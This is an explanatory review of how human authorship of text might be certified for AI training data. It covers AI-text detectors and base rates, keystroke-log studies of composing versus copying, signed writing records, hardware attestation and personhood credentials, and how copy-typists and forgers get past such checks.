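# Certifying human-written text for AI training: keystroke logs, hardware attestation and personhood credentials

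## What would have to be certified, and why

Certifying a text as human-written means attaching evidence that a person wrote it, in a form a stranger can check. Teachers and editors have wanted such evidence since chatbots began writing passable essays. Developers of language models, the programs behind those chatbots, want it too, because they train their models on other people's writing and nobody knows how much of the writing now available came from a model.

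A language model learns by predicting tokens, which are words or parts of words, across a collection of text called its training corpus. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers, puts the usual size of a corpus between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive that holds more than 300 billion pages and adds three to five billion a month. Developers clean the pages before training, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains for newcomers. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model with unusually full documentation, the developers began with 252.6 billion documents and kept 38.7 billion. A fluent article by a chatbot would pass all of their filters, which removed documents that were very short, very long, repetitive, low in letters and digits, or not in English.

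Corpus contamination is the presence of machine-written text in a corpus that its users intend or assume to be human-written. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect it, assumes that an unknown fraction of a corpus came from models, some of which may themselves have been trained on model output. Contamination can be unintentional, since people post model output online and later crawls collect it. It concerns developers partly because training successive generations of models on such text can reduce their quality or variety (model collapse), and partly because measuring machine-written text requires a comparison sample that is certainly human-written.

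The usual substitute for proof that a person wrote a text is the text's date. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) kept only human text from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh, used the same cut-off, but about a third of the "human" passages sampled were defective, and some read like machine translation, which is much older than ChatGPT. The cut-off also now excludes four years of writing, so a developer who wants human text about anything recent has to find other evidence.

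### What the finished text still shows

As of late 2026, some detectors can often identify machine-written text from the text alone. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested detectors on some 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model given a simple prompt, each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Carbon flagged one.

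Detectors are less accurate when authorship is mixed or the material is unfamiliar. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote the prose, the leading commercial detectors labelled the prose correctly only 77 to 81% of the time. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human, though some of those flagged may have been machine-written. Detectors that anyone can download can do far worse in languages other than English. The Kazakh study found that detectors trained on English flagged human writing as machine-generated and also missed machine text.

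There is also a floor under the error that no engineering removes. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works it out for the simplest case. Let P_H(x) be the probability that human writing yields the text x, and P_A(x) the probability that a machine yields it, and suppose the two sources are equally common. The ideal detector picks whichever source is likelier to have produced the text in front of it. Its average error, summed over all possible texts, is

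½ Σ min{P_H(x), P_A(x)}

This reaches zero only if no text could come from both sources. The overlap between the sources has to be measured, and the results of Desai and colleagues suggest that it is small for unedited English prose of several hundred words. But any such measurement applies only to the texts tested, and both people and models change how they write.

Schnell's larger point concerns what can be inferred from a detector's result. A detector reports which of two sources a text resembles, but "a person wrote this" is a claim about the text's history, and different histories can produce identical words. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) formalizes the problem with two writers who leave behind the same prompt and the same finished document. One worked out the claims herself and asked a model to polish them. The other pasted in a prompt, claims included, that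 an earlier model call had produced. Any method that looks only at the prompt and the document must give both writers the same score, so in the worst case it misjudges one of them by at least half of the contribution at stake. Amin, Lu and Yin grant that estimates can still be accurate on average where people's working habits are stable, but their argument rules out a universal certificate for individual texts based only on the prompt and document. They conclude that certifying individual texts requires someone to keep evidence of how each text was produced, such as authenticated logs or revision histories, which is generally called process-based evidence.

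### Three claims inside one phrase

Before comparing kinds of evidence it helps to take "human-written" apart, because the phrase runs together at least three claims:

- Presence: a real person stood behind the text.
- Typing: a person pressed the keys.
- Composing: a person chose the words.

When only people wrote essays, there was little reason to separate these claims. Now one can easily be true without another, and the available evidence is much more relevant to some than to others.

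The easiest evidence to produce is the author's own declaration. Schnell's article ends with a good example, which states where a chatbot proposed structures and drafted passages, which parts he rewrote, and what he checked. A keystroke log is a timed record of key presses, releases, deletions and cursor movements during writing. A signed writing record packages such a log with a digital signature, so that a reader can detect later tampering. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing platform that issues one. Attestation is a signed statement by a device, program or institution that something is true, and hardware attestation is signed with a key held in a protected chip. A personhood credential, as defined in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), certifies that its issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not had one from that issuer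 before. It does not reveal which person the holder is.

| Evidence | Presence | Typing | Composing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's declaration | On the author's word | On the author's word | On the author's word, but in as much detail as the author likes |
| Keystroke log | Indirectly, if the typing looks human | Yes; this is its main use | Weakly, through pauses and revisions |
| Signed writing record | As for the log | As for the log, plus protection against later changes | Weakly; it can also list pasted text and built-in AI help |
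| Hardware attestation | No | Partly: it covers the state of the machine that recorded the keys | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes, for the account holder | No | No |

The entry "weakly" for keystroke logs reflects a disagreement about what they can show. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) argues that key timing reflects planning and revising, so a log contains traces of composition. Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, holds that timing alone can confirm that a human operated the keyboard, but not that the same person originated the text.

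Condrey (2026) points out in *Witnessd* that a valid signature proves possession of a key, and anyone can sign a chatbot's essay. A protected chip adds a signed report on the state of the machine, which makes a doctored log harder to pass off as genuine. Condrey's company builds tools of this kind, which lends some weight to the paper's admission that its typing evidence cannot prove that the typist originated the ideas or did not copy them.

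The personhood credential is the narrowest of the five. The issuer checks the person at enrolment, perhaps months before the writing, and the holder could later let a program post under the account. Adler and colleagues suggest that creators could attach a credential to a piece of content as strong evidence that a human was involved, but a person can be involved in a text without composing it.

The claims in the table can be checked against a case of copy-typing, which means typing out by hand what someone or something else composed. A data company pays a writer for human essays. He asks a chatbot for 800 words on tidal power, reads them off his phone, types them into the company's recording editor, and signs a statement that the work is his own. His personhood credential is genuine, nobody has tampered with his computer, and the chip correctly reports the computer's state. The log holds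 thousands of real key presses, and the signature on the writing record is valid. This evidence supports the claims of presence and typing, which are both true. The claim of composing is false, and the only evidence that directly addresses it is his declaration, which is a lie. The rhythm of his pauses may hint that he was copying. Zhu and colleagues also log each time a writer leaves the editor window, but he never left it because the chatbot was on his phone. They acknowledge this gap, writing that their certificate "is not an authorship verdict".

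When someone types out a model's essay by hand, the finished text is the evidence most likely to expose them. Retyping leaves the words unchanged, so a detector that would have caught the essay pasted in will also catch it typed in. The writer can avoid this by retelling the essay in their own words. Detectors will then mostly classify the prose as human, which it is, and only the ideas can still reveal the source. Desai and colleagues tested models on texts that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. The leading commercial models correctly identified the source of the ideas between 30% and 98% of the time.

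### Mixed authorship is a problem of definition

Whether a writer who retells an essay has composed it depends on how composing is defined, and so does the status of a lot of honest writing. Someone who dictates a letter composes without typing. Adler and colleagues describe a man who lost fluent speech after a medical incident and now talks on the phone through an AI voice. Companies that filter out machine voices keep flagging him, even though he is present and the thoughts are his. A novelist who writes in Polish and has a model produce the English is responsible for the whole story but perhaps for none of the English words. One student lets a chatbot fix the grammar of a finished draft, while another accepts a chatbot's outline and writes every sentence. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) describes a scheme that sorts such cases by what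 the writer and the AI each contribute: the writer plans and the AI carries out the plan, the AI expands the writer's draft, the AI plans and the writer carries out the plan, or the AI only gives feedback.

Schnell writes a label such as "human" or "AI" as Y = g(Z), where Z is the full history of a document and g is a rule somebody chose for reducing that history to one word. A detector predicts Y from the finished text X, and it can be very accurate even when g has little to do with what the user wanted to know.

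Careful people define AI-written text differently. The benchmarks in the study by Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even if the edit is light. In one benchmark, the lightest version changes a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. Because the two definitions give the same documents different labels, the researchers did not score Pangram on the AI-assisted category. Amin and colleagues report that the US Copyright Office has also set a rule for authorship, concluding that merely providing prompts does not make someone the author of the output.

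A developer worried about model collapse would probably care mostly about where the words came from, so it might reject a machine translation of a human novel but accept text that a person wrote from a chatbot's outline. A school could easily want the reverse. A certificate therefore needs to state which kinds of help it permits and whether it certifies that a person was present, typed the text or composed it. Otherwise nobody can work out how often the certificate is wrong, because nobody has defined what counts as an error.

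### False alarms, misses and base rates

Once the boundary is fixed, a test can make two kinds of error. Its false-alarm rate is the share of genuine human writing it wrongly flags, and its miss rate is the share of copied or machine-written text it wrongly accepts. How far to trust a result also depends on the base rate, the share of machine-written text in the collection before testing.

Schnell considers 10,000 essays and a test whose false-alarm and miss rates are both 5%. He counts the flagged essays for base rates of 1% and 50%. The table uses the same arithmetic to add a base rate of 90% and the number of essays the test accepts.

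| Base rate | Flagged: machine / human | Share of flags that are right | Accepted: human / machine | Machine share of accepted essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 / 495 | 16% | 9,405 / 5 | 0.05% |
| 50% | 4,750 / 250 | 95% | 4,750 / 250 | 5% |
| 90% | 8,550 / 50 | 99% | 950 / 450 | 32% |

Where cheating is rare, five out of six flags land on honest students, so the test gives a teacher a very poor basis for an accusation. The same test in the same setting works very well for a corpus builder, who keeps only the text that passes, because almost all of that text is human-written. When 90% of the text is machine-written, the test suits the teacher better than the corpus builder, because nearly every flag is right but about a third of the text that passes as human came from a machine.

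The most harmful errors for a developer are misses, where AI text passes as human, especially in heavily contaminated sources. False alarms matter less to a developer. The Olmo 3 team discarded 85% of its documents for other reasons, and losing some good human pages as well would be bearable. The loss would matter more to a person who wrote one of those pages and was denied a certificate because of the test.

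The 5% miss rate in the example also depends on the machine-written essays being ordinary ones. The writer with the phone chose his method because it gets past the log, and a test's miss rate for people like him may be very different from the rate its makers measured on texts from people who were not trying to evade detection.

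## Keystroke logs: telling composing from copying

The writer who typed out a chatbot's essay from his phone left the data company a log with a row for every key he pressed. Someone composing the same 800 words at the keyboard would have left a different log. Researchers were measuring the difference before chatbots could write a decent essay, partly to catch students who had paid someone else to write theirs.

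### What a log records

*The KLiCKe Corpus* (Tian, Crossley and Van Waes, 2025) describes a typical keystroke logger, a small program inside a web page. It records the time of each key press and release, the gap since the previous press, and any change to the text. The corpus is a public collection of 4,992 essays by adults in the United States, each with its keystroke log.

Here is an invented excerpt in a similar format. The writer has typed "Tide mill are " and last pressed a key at 41,000 milliseconds.

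| Event | Key | Pressed (ms) | Released (ms) | Gap since last press (ms) | Cursor position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o | 43,610 | 43,702 | 2,610 | 15 |
| 2 | l | 43,775 | 43,861 | 165 | 16 |
| 3 | d | 43,928 | 44,021 | 153 | 17 |
| 4 | Backspace | 45,168 | 45,240 | 1,240 | 16 |
| 5 | Backspace | 45,318 | 45,388 | 150 | 15 |
| 6 | Backspace | 45,465 | 45,537 | 147 | 14 |
| 7 | r | 46,105 | 46,193 | 640 | 15 |
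| 8 | a | 46,262 | 46,360 | 157 | 16 |
| 9 | r | 46,431 | 46,516 | 169 | 17 |
| 10 | e | 46,589 | 46,679 | 158 | 18 |
| 11 | Mouse click | 48,919 | 49,004 | 2,330 | 9 |
| 12 | s | 49,540 | 49,634 | 621 | 10 |

The writer pauses, types "old", replaces it with "rare", and then goes back to add the missing "s" to "mills". The finished text reads "Tide mills are rare", with no sign of "old".

Researchers reduce such rows to features. Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, count gaps above 200 milliseconds as pauses, because shorter gaps mostly reflect how fast fingers can move. They count gaps above two seconds separately, since these usually go with planning or revising. A burst is a stretch of typing that ends in a two-second pause or in a revision. The ten key presses between the two long gaps above form a burst that ended in a pause, and "old"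 is a burst that ended in a revision. A deletion removes text, and an insertion adds characters to text the writer has already passed, as the final "s" does. Another useful feature is the share of typed characters that remain in the finished text, which is five of eight in the excerpt.

Someone copying "Tide mills are rare" from a phone would probably press about nineteen keys in order, pausing briefly whenever they looked at the screen.

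### Why composing should leave more traces

The usual explanation starts from the work of John Hayes and Linda Flower, who around 1980 studied writing by having people think aloud as they wrote. They divided writing into planning, putting ideas into words, and revising, and observed that writers keep moving back and forth between the three. Crossley and colleagues use a later version with four processes, in which the writer proposes an idea, translates it into words, transcribes the words, and evaluates the result. These processes overlap and interrupt each other, so writers stop typing to work out what to say next and go back to change text they dislike.

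Copying involves little besides transcription, which older research on typists describes as two loops. An outer loop reads the next word or two into memory, and an inner loop produces the letters. A copier therefore has reason to pause briefly between words and to fix typing slips on the spot, but no reason to stop for twelve seconds before a sentence or go back to insert a clause in an earlier paragraph.

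Deane, Roth and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral Differences Between Retyping, Drafting, and Editing*, tested predictions of this kind at ETS, an American testing organization. They logged the keystrokes of 463 eighth-graders at one school as they retyped a printed article about *Huckleberry Finn*, drafted an essay on whether schools should sell junk food, and later edited the essay. When copying, students rarely paused for long except between words, and they made only local corrections. When drafting, they paused longer at the starts of words and sentences, backspaced a lot, and jumped back into the most recent sentence. When editing, they paused for a very long time, jumped to another place in the text, and made a small change.

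These students typed more slowly when copying than when drafting, as Deane and colleagues had predicted, because a copier has to keep switching between reading and typing. *Detecting contract cheating using learning analytics* (2019) found that 62 university students typed more slowly when writing freely than when copying. Typing speed alone is therefore a poor guide, but pauses and revisions differed between composing and copying in the same direction in both studies.

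The 2019 experiment also had students copy out an essay of their own. The resulting logs resembled their logs from copying somebody else's essay, and a clustering method could separate both from free writing. This seriously limits certification, because a log can show only whether the typist composed the text at that keyboard during that session. Someone who composes a draft on paper and then types it up will look like a copier.

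### A near-perfect score in the laboratory

The best-known result comes from Crossley and colleagues, who hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write argumentative essays in 30 minutes. They collected 4,992 acceptable essays, which make up KLiCke, and picked 500 that had scored above average, reasoning that good essays would be more like a chatbot's. Different workers then each retyped one of the 500 word for word, with the original displayed beside the typing box. This produced 500 logs of people composing the texts and 500 of people copying them. The texts averaged 365 words.

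The differences were large.

| Average per essay | Composed | Copied |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause | 1.65 s | 0.75 s |
| Pause before a sentence | 12.7 s | 3.9 s |
| Pauses inside words | 409 | 765 |
| Insertions | 33 | 4 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Share of typed text that survived | 82% | 95% |

Crossley and colleagues trained several standard classifiers on 65 such features, using 70% of the logs. The best, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), misclassified three of the remaining 300 logs, an accuracy of 99%. The weakest was 96% accurate.

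The number of words deleted varied widely among composed essays. The standard deviation was 131, larger than the average, so many honest writers deleted very little. Crossley and colleagues examined two essays labeled as composed that the model had classified as copied. One writer had made no insertions and the other had made three. The model may have been right, since both essays were free of spelling and grammar mistakes and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, was already available. The writers may instead have planned each sentence before typing it. Tian and colleagues report that about 32% of all the essays submitted for the corpus were plagiarized. They removed those after a software check and a manual one, but a search for matching sources would not find an essay that a language model had just written.

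The main weakness of the experiment is that the two groups differed in more than copying. Crossley and colleagues collected the composed and copied logs at different times, from different people, under different rules. Tian and colleagues explain that the essay writers could not submit until 30 minutes had passed, but Crossley and colleagues mention no such rule for the copiers. Some of the extra pausing in the composed essays may come from people waiting until they could submit, and a classifier will use any difference that helps it separate the groups. The copiers also had no reason to hide what they were doing. With only 150 composed essays in the test, a measured false-alarm rate of 1% could reflect a true rate of nearly 5%.

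### Paraphrase is much harder to spot

Most people who want to pass off a chatbot's answer can reword it instead of copying it exactly, so *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (Roh, Kumar and Ngo, 2025) separated paraphrasing from copying. In a supervised room, 69 university students in Korea answered six questions in each of three ways: unaided, by rewording a ChatGPT answer, and by typing out a ChatGPT answer exactly. The answers were 100 to 120 words long, and a researcher checked that students had actually paraphrased when asked to. The study tested its classifiers only on students whose typing was not in the training data.

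The strongest one used how long people held keys and how quickly they moved from key to key. It sorted the answers like this:

| What the student did | Labelled unaided | Labelled paraphrased | Labelled copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote unaided | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| Paraphrased ChatGPT | 15% | 83% | 2% |
| Copied ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Copying was always detected, but about one paraphrase in seven passed as unaided writing. Classifiers that used pauses, bursts and deletions did worse, and one mistook 29% of paraphrases for unaided writing. All the classifiers did far better than 18 Korean-speaking readers who saw only the finished answers. The readers recognized 42% of the paraphrases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

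The account of writing above helps explain this result. Somebody who rewords a chatbot's answer no longer has to come up with the ideas, but still has to find the words, type them and judge them, so most of the pauses and revisions remain. Keystroke logs therefore add least for reworded chatbot text, which text detectors also struggle to identify.

*Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) reports a larger comparison. Students in India answered questions unaided in one session and with ChatGPT in the next. One group of 34 typed out ChatGPT's answers exactly, and another group of 90 reworded them. Because everyone wrote unaided first, practice and familiarity with the task may account for some of the difference between sessions.

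They report their results as F1 scores, which combine two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are copied or paraphrased. Recall is the share of copied or paraphrased texts that the detector flags. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

usually multiplied by 100. A detector that flags 90 of 100 copied texts and wrongly flags 10 of 100 genuine ones has an F1 of 90. The scale has a high floor, though. In a collection that is half copied, a detector that flags everything has perfect recall, a precision of one half, and an F1 of 67.

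Mehta and colleagues compared two decision-tree detectors, LightGBM and CatBoost, with TypeNet, a neural network that processes key presses in sequence.

| Test | LightGBM | CatBoost | TypeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied ChatGPT answers | 90.9 | 90.3 | 82.2 |
| Paraphrased ChatGPT answers | 76.4 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
| New people, all datasets pooled | 97.0 | 97.2 | 68.5 |
| All ChatGPT answers, after training only on two older datasets | 72.0 | 71.6 | 71.1 |

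The tree-based detectors lose about 15 points on paraphrased answers. TypeNet seems to do better on these, but its score falls to 75.1 when the test mixes copied and paraphrased answers.

The bottom row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use such a detector on writing it was not built for. LightGBM scored 72.0 while putting nearly everything in one class, with error rates of 94.9% on one class of text and 1.0% on the other. Mehta and colleagues label the two error rates inconsistently, so it is hard to tell whether the 94.9% were honest answers flagged or ChatGPT answers accepted, but the detector would be useless either way. Across all the tests on unfamiliar datasets, F1 ranged from 54 to 88.

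The older datasets are also unusual examples of cheating, so the scores of 97 are less impressive than they look. In one, from Stony Brook University, people produced the "copied" texts by retyping their own writing. In the other, from the University at Buffalo, everyone copied from the same Steve Jobs speech. The tree-based detectors were given features such as nouns per sentence and the number of named entities along with the timings, so they may have learned partly to recognize the speech.

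Mehta and colleagues conclude that keystrokes distinguish composing from copying better than the text alone, but the text-only methods they tested were DetectGPT, an early detector, and a general-purpose Llama model. Both did far worse than the commercial detectors that Desai and colleagues tested. For essays copied word for word, the best text detectors are now at least as convincing as any of these logs.

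### Copying in a real exam

People take the Duolingo English Test at home to prove their English. One task gives them 30 seconds to read a question and five minutes to type an answer. Pasting is disabled, so anyone using a chatbot or a prepared answer has to type it in. In *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025) had access to logs from people who had done this in an exam that mattered to them.

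Niu and colleagues assembled 12,000 copied answers and 126,000 clean ones from January to August 2024. An answer counted as copied only if the exam's human reviewers had used both an AI-text detector and the video recording to confirm outside help. Clean answers came from people with no earlier violations, in sessions where reviewers found nothing wrong. They trained their models on 60% of the answers, tuned them on 20%, and tested them on the remaining 20%.

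For each key press, the models received only its type (input, deletion, cursor movement or other), whether it was punctuation, its timings, the cursor position and the text length, not the text of the answer. The best model processed this data with a network that detects short rhythms, then with a transformer, the design behind chatbots, which can relate distant parts of a sequence.

Niu and colleagues report two measures. The first, AUROC, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen copied answer a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing scores 50%. The second is the share of copied answers caught when the threshold is set to flag only 1% of clean answers.

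| Model | AUROC | Copying caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on summary features | 84.9% | 11.1% |
| LightGBM on summary features | 86.6% | 12.6% |
| Short-rhythm network alone | 85.0% | 15.2% |
| Short-rhythm network plus LSTM (an older sequence model) | 94.8% | 39.1% |
| Short-rhythm network plus transformer | 95.2% | 41.4% |

The model misses most of the copying despite an AUROC of 95% because AUROC compares the two groups overall, while the 1% false-positive limit depends entirely on the honest people whose typing looks most like copying. The test portion has about 25,200 clean answers, so the threshold must be high enough that only about 252 of them exceed it. More than half of the real copies score below that threshold.

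Niu and colleagues want human reviewers to treat the scores as one piece of evidence, and they warn that reviewers cannot see why the model flagged someone. They also checked whether false alarms were equally common across regions of the world.

### How 99% and 41% can both be right

The gap between the two numbers comes from the conditions. Using different measures, accuracy in one case and copies caught at a fixed false-alarm rate in the other, explains very little of it. Crossley and colleagues' random forest wrongly flagged one or two of 150 composed essays and missed one or two of 150 copies, so in Duolingo's terms it caught about 99% of copying at a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

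Text length probably has a large effect on how well keystroke logs separate composing from copying. The essays in Crossley and colleagues' study were 365 words long and took half an hour to write, which left time for dozens of insertions and long pauses. A five-minute answer has room for far fewer. Crossley and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Conijn and colleagues, in which a classifier reached only 78% accuracy on emails and a copied fable of around 650 characters each.

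Honest writers also differ. People taking a timed English exam may write straight through without revising, which would make them look more like copiers. Cheats know they are being watched, and some probably mix prepared sentences with their own or take dictation from a helper, unlike hired typists copying a text displayed beside the typing box. Separate experiments have tested how well people can disguise copying when they try to.

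The comparison in the exam is also fairer because both groups did the same task on the same platform under the same time limit. Differences between two rounds of data collection therefore could not help a model tell the groups apart. In the Duolingo table, the two models that use summary features are the closest match to Crossley and colleagues' approach, and they caught 11% and 13%.

Errors in Duolingo's labels may make the 41% too high or too low. If some of the "clean" answers came from cheats whom reviewers missed, the model's correct flags were counted as errors, and its true performance is better. But a text detector and a camera had already caught the confirmed cheats, so the test leaves out careful cheats, and the model might do worse on them. The missing careful cheats probably matter more to a developer.

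A developer could use a much lower threshold than Duolingo's, because it loses little by discarding good human text. Copied answers made up 8.7% of Duolingo's dataset, and removing everything the best model flags at a 1% false-alarm rate would reduce that only to 5.3%. Niu and colleagues do not report results for other thresholds, but the AUROC limits how bad they can be. AUROC is the catch rate averaged over every possible false-alarm rate, and the catch rate never falls as the threshold drops. With an AUROC of 95.2%, the model must catch at least 76% of copied answers at a false-alarm rate of 20%. Discarding a fifth of the honest answers would therefore leave a collection in which at most 2.8% were copied.

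### Features that change with the task

A plausible cause of the fall on unfamiliar datasets is that the same person types differently from one assignment to the next. *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features in Longitudinal Student Writing*, a 2026 study of middle-school students, followed the same writers over many assignments and found that most keystroke features varied widely within one student. Only a few low-level timings related to producing individual words were moderately stable. Deane and colleagues cite earlier work with similar results. When students wrote two similar essays, the correlation across the two essays was between 0.39 and 0.74 for pauses inside words, but no higher than 0.22 for pauses between sentences.

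A recorded sample of each writer's normal typing, often suggested as a baseline for later work, is of limited use for telling composing from copying. The features that stay stable mostly help to identify the writer, and a feature that hardly changes whatever the person is doing reveals little about whether they are composing. The features that theory connects with composing, such as long pauses between sentences, depend heavily on the assignment.

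Roh and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Classifiers based on key timings were more accurate than those based on pauses, bursts and deletions when the training and test questions were alike. When the researchers trained on easier questions and tested on harder ones, or the reverse, the key-timing classifiers dropped below 72% accuracy, while the others stayed between 81% and 87%. Outside a laboratory, the test questions usually differ from the training questions.

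*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, by Condrey, tries to avoid the problem by looking at where in the text pauses fall. Each word gets a difficulty score, for example how surprising it is given the words before it. The measure is the rank correlation between these scores and the lengths of the pauses just before the words. It would be 1 if longer pauses always came before harder words, and 0 if the two were unrelated. People who are composing should slow down before difficult material because they are still producing it. Condrey gives typical values of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. A slow typist can score as high as a fast one because the measure only compares pauses within a single session.

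The evidence for this idea is thin so far. The values for composing and copying come from different datasets, with different people doing different tasks, much like the two rounds of collection in the Crossley experiment. A classifier that Condrey trained on KLiCKe reached an AUROC of 0.83, but only one of its seven simple features was a proxy for the new correlation, and the two most important were other measures of how irregular the typing was. The test also compared genuine logs with pasted text and artificial timings, so it provides little evidence about detecting someone who retypes text from a phone.

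A developer buying human text would most need a test on ordinary work, and these experiments do not provide one. Crossley and colleagues point out that their essays were unusual because they were written in one sitting, when most writing is spread across days, places and programs. A novelist's log might cover months, with some chapters typed up from notebooks, some pasted in from an old file, and a few pages dictated. Deane and colleagues had trouble even with eighth-graders in class, because the students kept drafting on the day set aside for editing. The researchers had to replay each essay log and decide by hand what the student had been doing.

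## How keystroke evidence fails against people who try to deceive it

Most of the copiers in those experiments had no reason to hide what they were doing. The cheats in the Duolingo exam did have a reason, and the best detector missed more than half of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers. A company that pays for human essays gives people a similar incentive. Someone who wants to sell it a chatbot's essay can copy-type the essay, which produces a genuine record of a person typing, or use software to supply artificial key timings without typing.

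Condrey points out in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* that copy-typing a 500-word essay at 50 words a minute takes ten minutes. Composing it would take about four times as long at the pace of Crossley and colleagues' essay writers. Forging the timing requires no typing, so one person could submit thousands of essays, which makes forgery the bigger worry for a developer buying text in bulk. But a forger, unlike a copy-typist, has to feed false events to whatever records the keys, so the developer can try to prevent forgery by protecting the recorder.

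Grammarly's *About Authorship* describes a feature that tracks a document as someone writes it, separates typed text from pasted text, and labels the typed part "Typed by human". A chatbot essay that someone retyped would presumably get that label, which would be accurate because a person did type it. Paying customers can add an AI-text detector to the report, which might identify the essay as AI-written from its wording.

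### A bot detector accepts every copier

Condrey's January 2026 paper contains the most developed argument that key timing shows that a person was typing but not where the words came from. Condrey's company, WritersLogic, works on authorship evidence, so it has a commercial interest in the view that timing alone is inadequate. The paper covers detectors that use only timing, not those that also analyze revisions, eye movements or the meaning of the text.

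Most of its experiments use one measure of how irregular the typing is:

δ = standard deviation of the gaps between key presses ÷ average gap

People type more irregularly than simple bots. In 13,000 writing sessions from a Stony Brook University collection, δ averaged 0.99, compared with 0.15 in 5,000 simulated bot sessions. A threshold of 0.269 separated the two groups perfectly. Condrey applied the same threshold to 34 sessions in which students in India had typed out chatbot essays. These sessions also averaged 0.99, and all 34 passed. So did 845 sessions of people copying other texts, from two further collections. With the threshold raised to 0.50, 98.5% of the copying sessions still passed.

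Condrey advises companies selling such systems to tell their customers that "this technology detects bots, not ghostwriters". That advice is plainly right for a detector with Condrey's threshold. Condrey set it to catch bots, at a level that every human session in the Stony Brook collection exceeded, and a test that passes all human typing will pass human copying too. The 100% pass rate is therefore little evidence about keystroke logs in general. Whether a log can separate copying from composing depends on differences between the two that a bot threshold does not measure.

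### The theorem and its assumptions

Condrey also offers a proof that no timing-only detector can tell copying from composing. It rests on three assumptions:

- The detector observes when the typist pressed the keys, and has no access to what the typist was thinking.
- For a given typist and a given sequence of characters, the timings follow the same probability distribution whether the typist composed the text or copied it.
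- The copier types the same sequence of characters that someone composing the text would have typed.

Call the timings τ, any measurement computed from them f(τ), the character sequence s, and the typist's habits of movement M. The theorem then states that

I(f(τ); provenance | s, M) = 0

where provenance means "composed" or "copied", and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, once you know who is typing and which characters they type, the timings reveal nothing about where the text came from. The proof is short. By the second assumption, the timings have the same distribution in both cases, so they carry no information about which case it is. No calculation on the timings can add information they lack, so every measurement f inherits the zero.

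The second assumption contains nearly all of the conclusion, and it is false for ordinary writers. In the experiment by Crossley and colleagues, composers paused about three times as long before a sentence as copiers did. The third assumption also fails if the sequence includes deleted characters, because composers deleted far more of what they typed. Condrey concedes that the second assumption is an idealization but argues that the real difference in timing is too small to be useful. Whether the argument holds in practice therefore depends on the size of that difference, which the theorem cannot determine.

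### Where 26% and 47% come from

To turn a difference into an error rate, Condrey uses a standard formula. Suppose a detector relies on one measurement. Its values form a bell curve for composed texts and another bell curve, equally wide, for copied texts. Let d be the distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the best cut-off lies halfway between the averages, at d/2 standard deviations from each. The share of each group that lands on the wrong side is

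error = Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a value drawn from the standard normal distribution falls below x.

Condrey uses two values of d, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The first, 1.28, is attributed to an experiment with fixed phrases. It puts the cut-off 0.64 standard deviations from each average, so the detector gets 26% of texts wrong (Φ(−0.64) = 0.26). The second, 0.14, comes from comparing the 34 copied sessions from India with 37 sessions in which students there wrote freely. With that value, the detector gets 47% wrong (Φ(−0.07) = 0.47), barely better than tossing a coin.

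The source of the 1.28 is unclear. Condrey credits both the figure and the idea of detecting AI use by δ to *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (Kundu, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), but neither appears in that paper. Kundu and colleagues trained a neural network on sequences of key presses, and it reached 81% accuracy on answers that 40 students had written with and without AI tools. Condrey also wrongly writes that earlier researchers had tested their detectors only against text entered without human typing. The students in Kundu's second session typed their AI-assisted answers, and Roh and colleagues had students type out ChatGPT's answers word for word.

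A bigger problem is that Condrey presents 26% as a floor for any detector, but the formula gives the error for a single measurement, and detectors can combine several. If n independent measurements each separate the groups by d, together they separate them by d√n. Four independent measurements with d = 1.28 would have a combined d of 2.56 and an error of 10%, and nine would bring the error below 3%. Real keystroke features share much of the same information, so the gain would be smaller, but a detector still doesn't have to rely on only one.

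The Indian data allow a direct comparison. Mehta and colleagues tested detectors with many features on copied chatbot answers from the same research project, again with 34 people, and got an F1 of about 91. Their two error rates were 4.0% and 12.2%. It isn't certain which one refers to honest answers, but the average is 8% either way. Condrey's formula gives 47% for irregularity alone. (A simple classifier that Condrey ran on irregularity alone got 39% of the 71 sessions wrong, which is already below the supposed floor, though with so few sessions that could be luck.)

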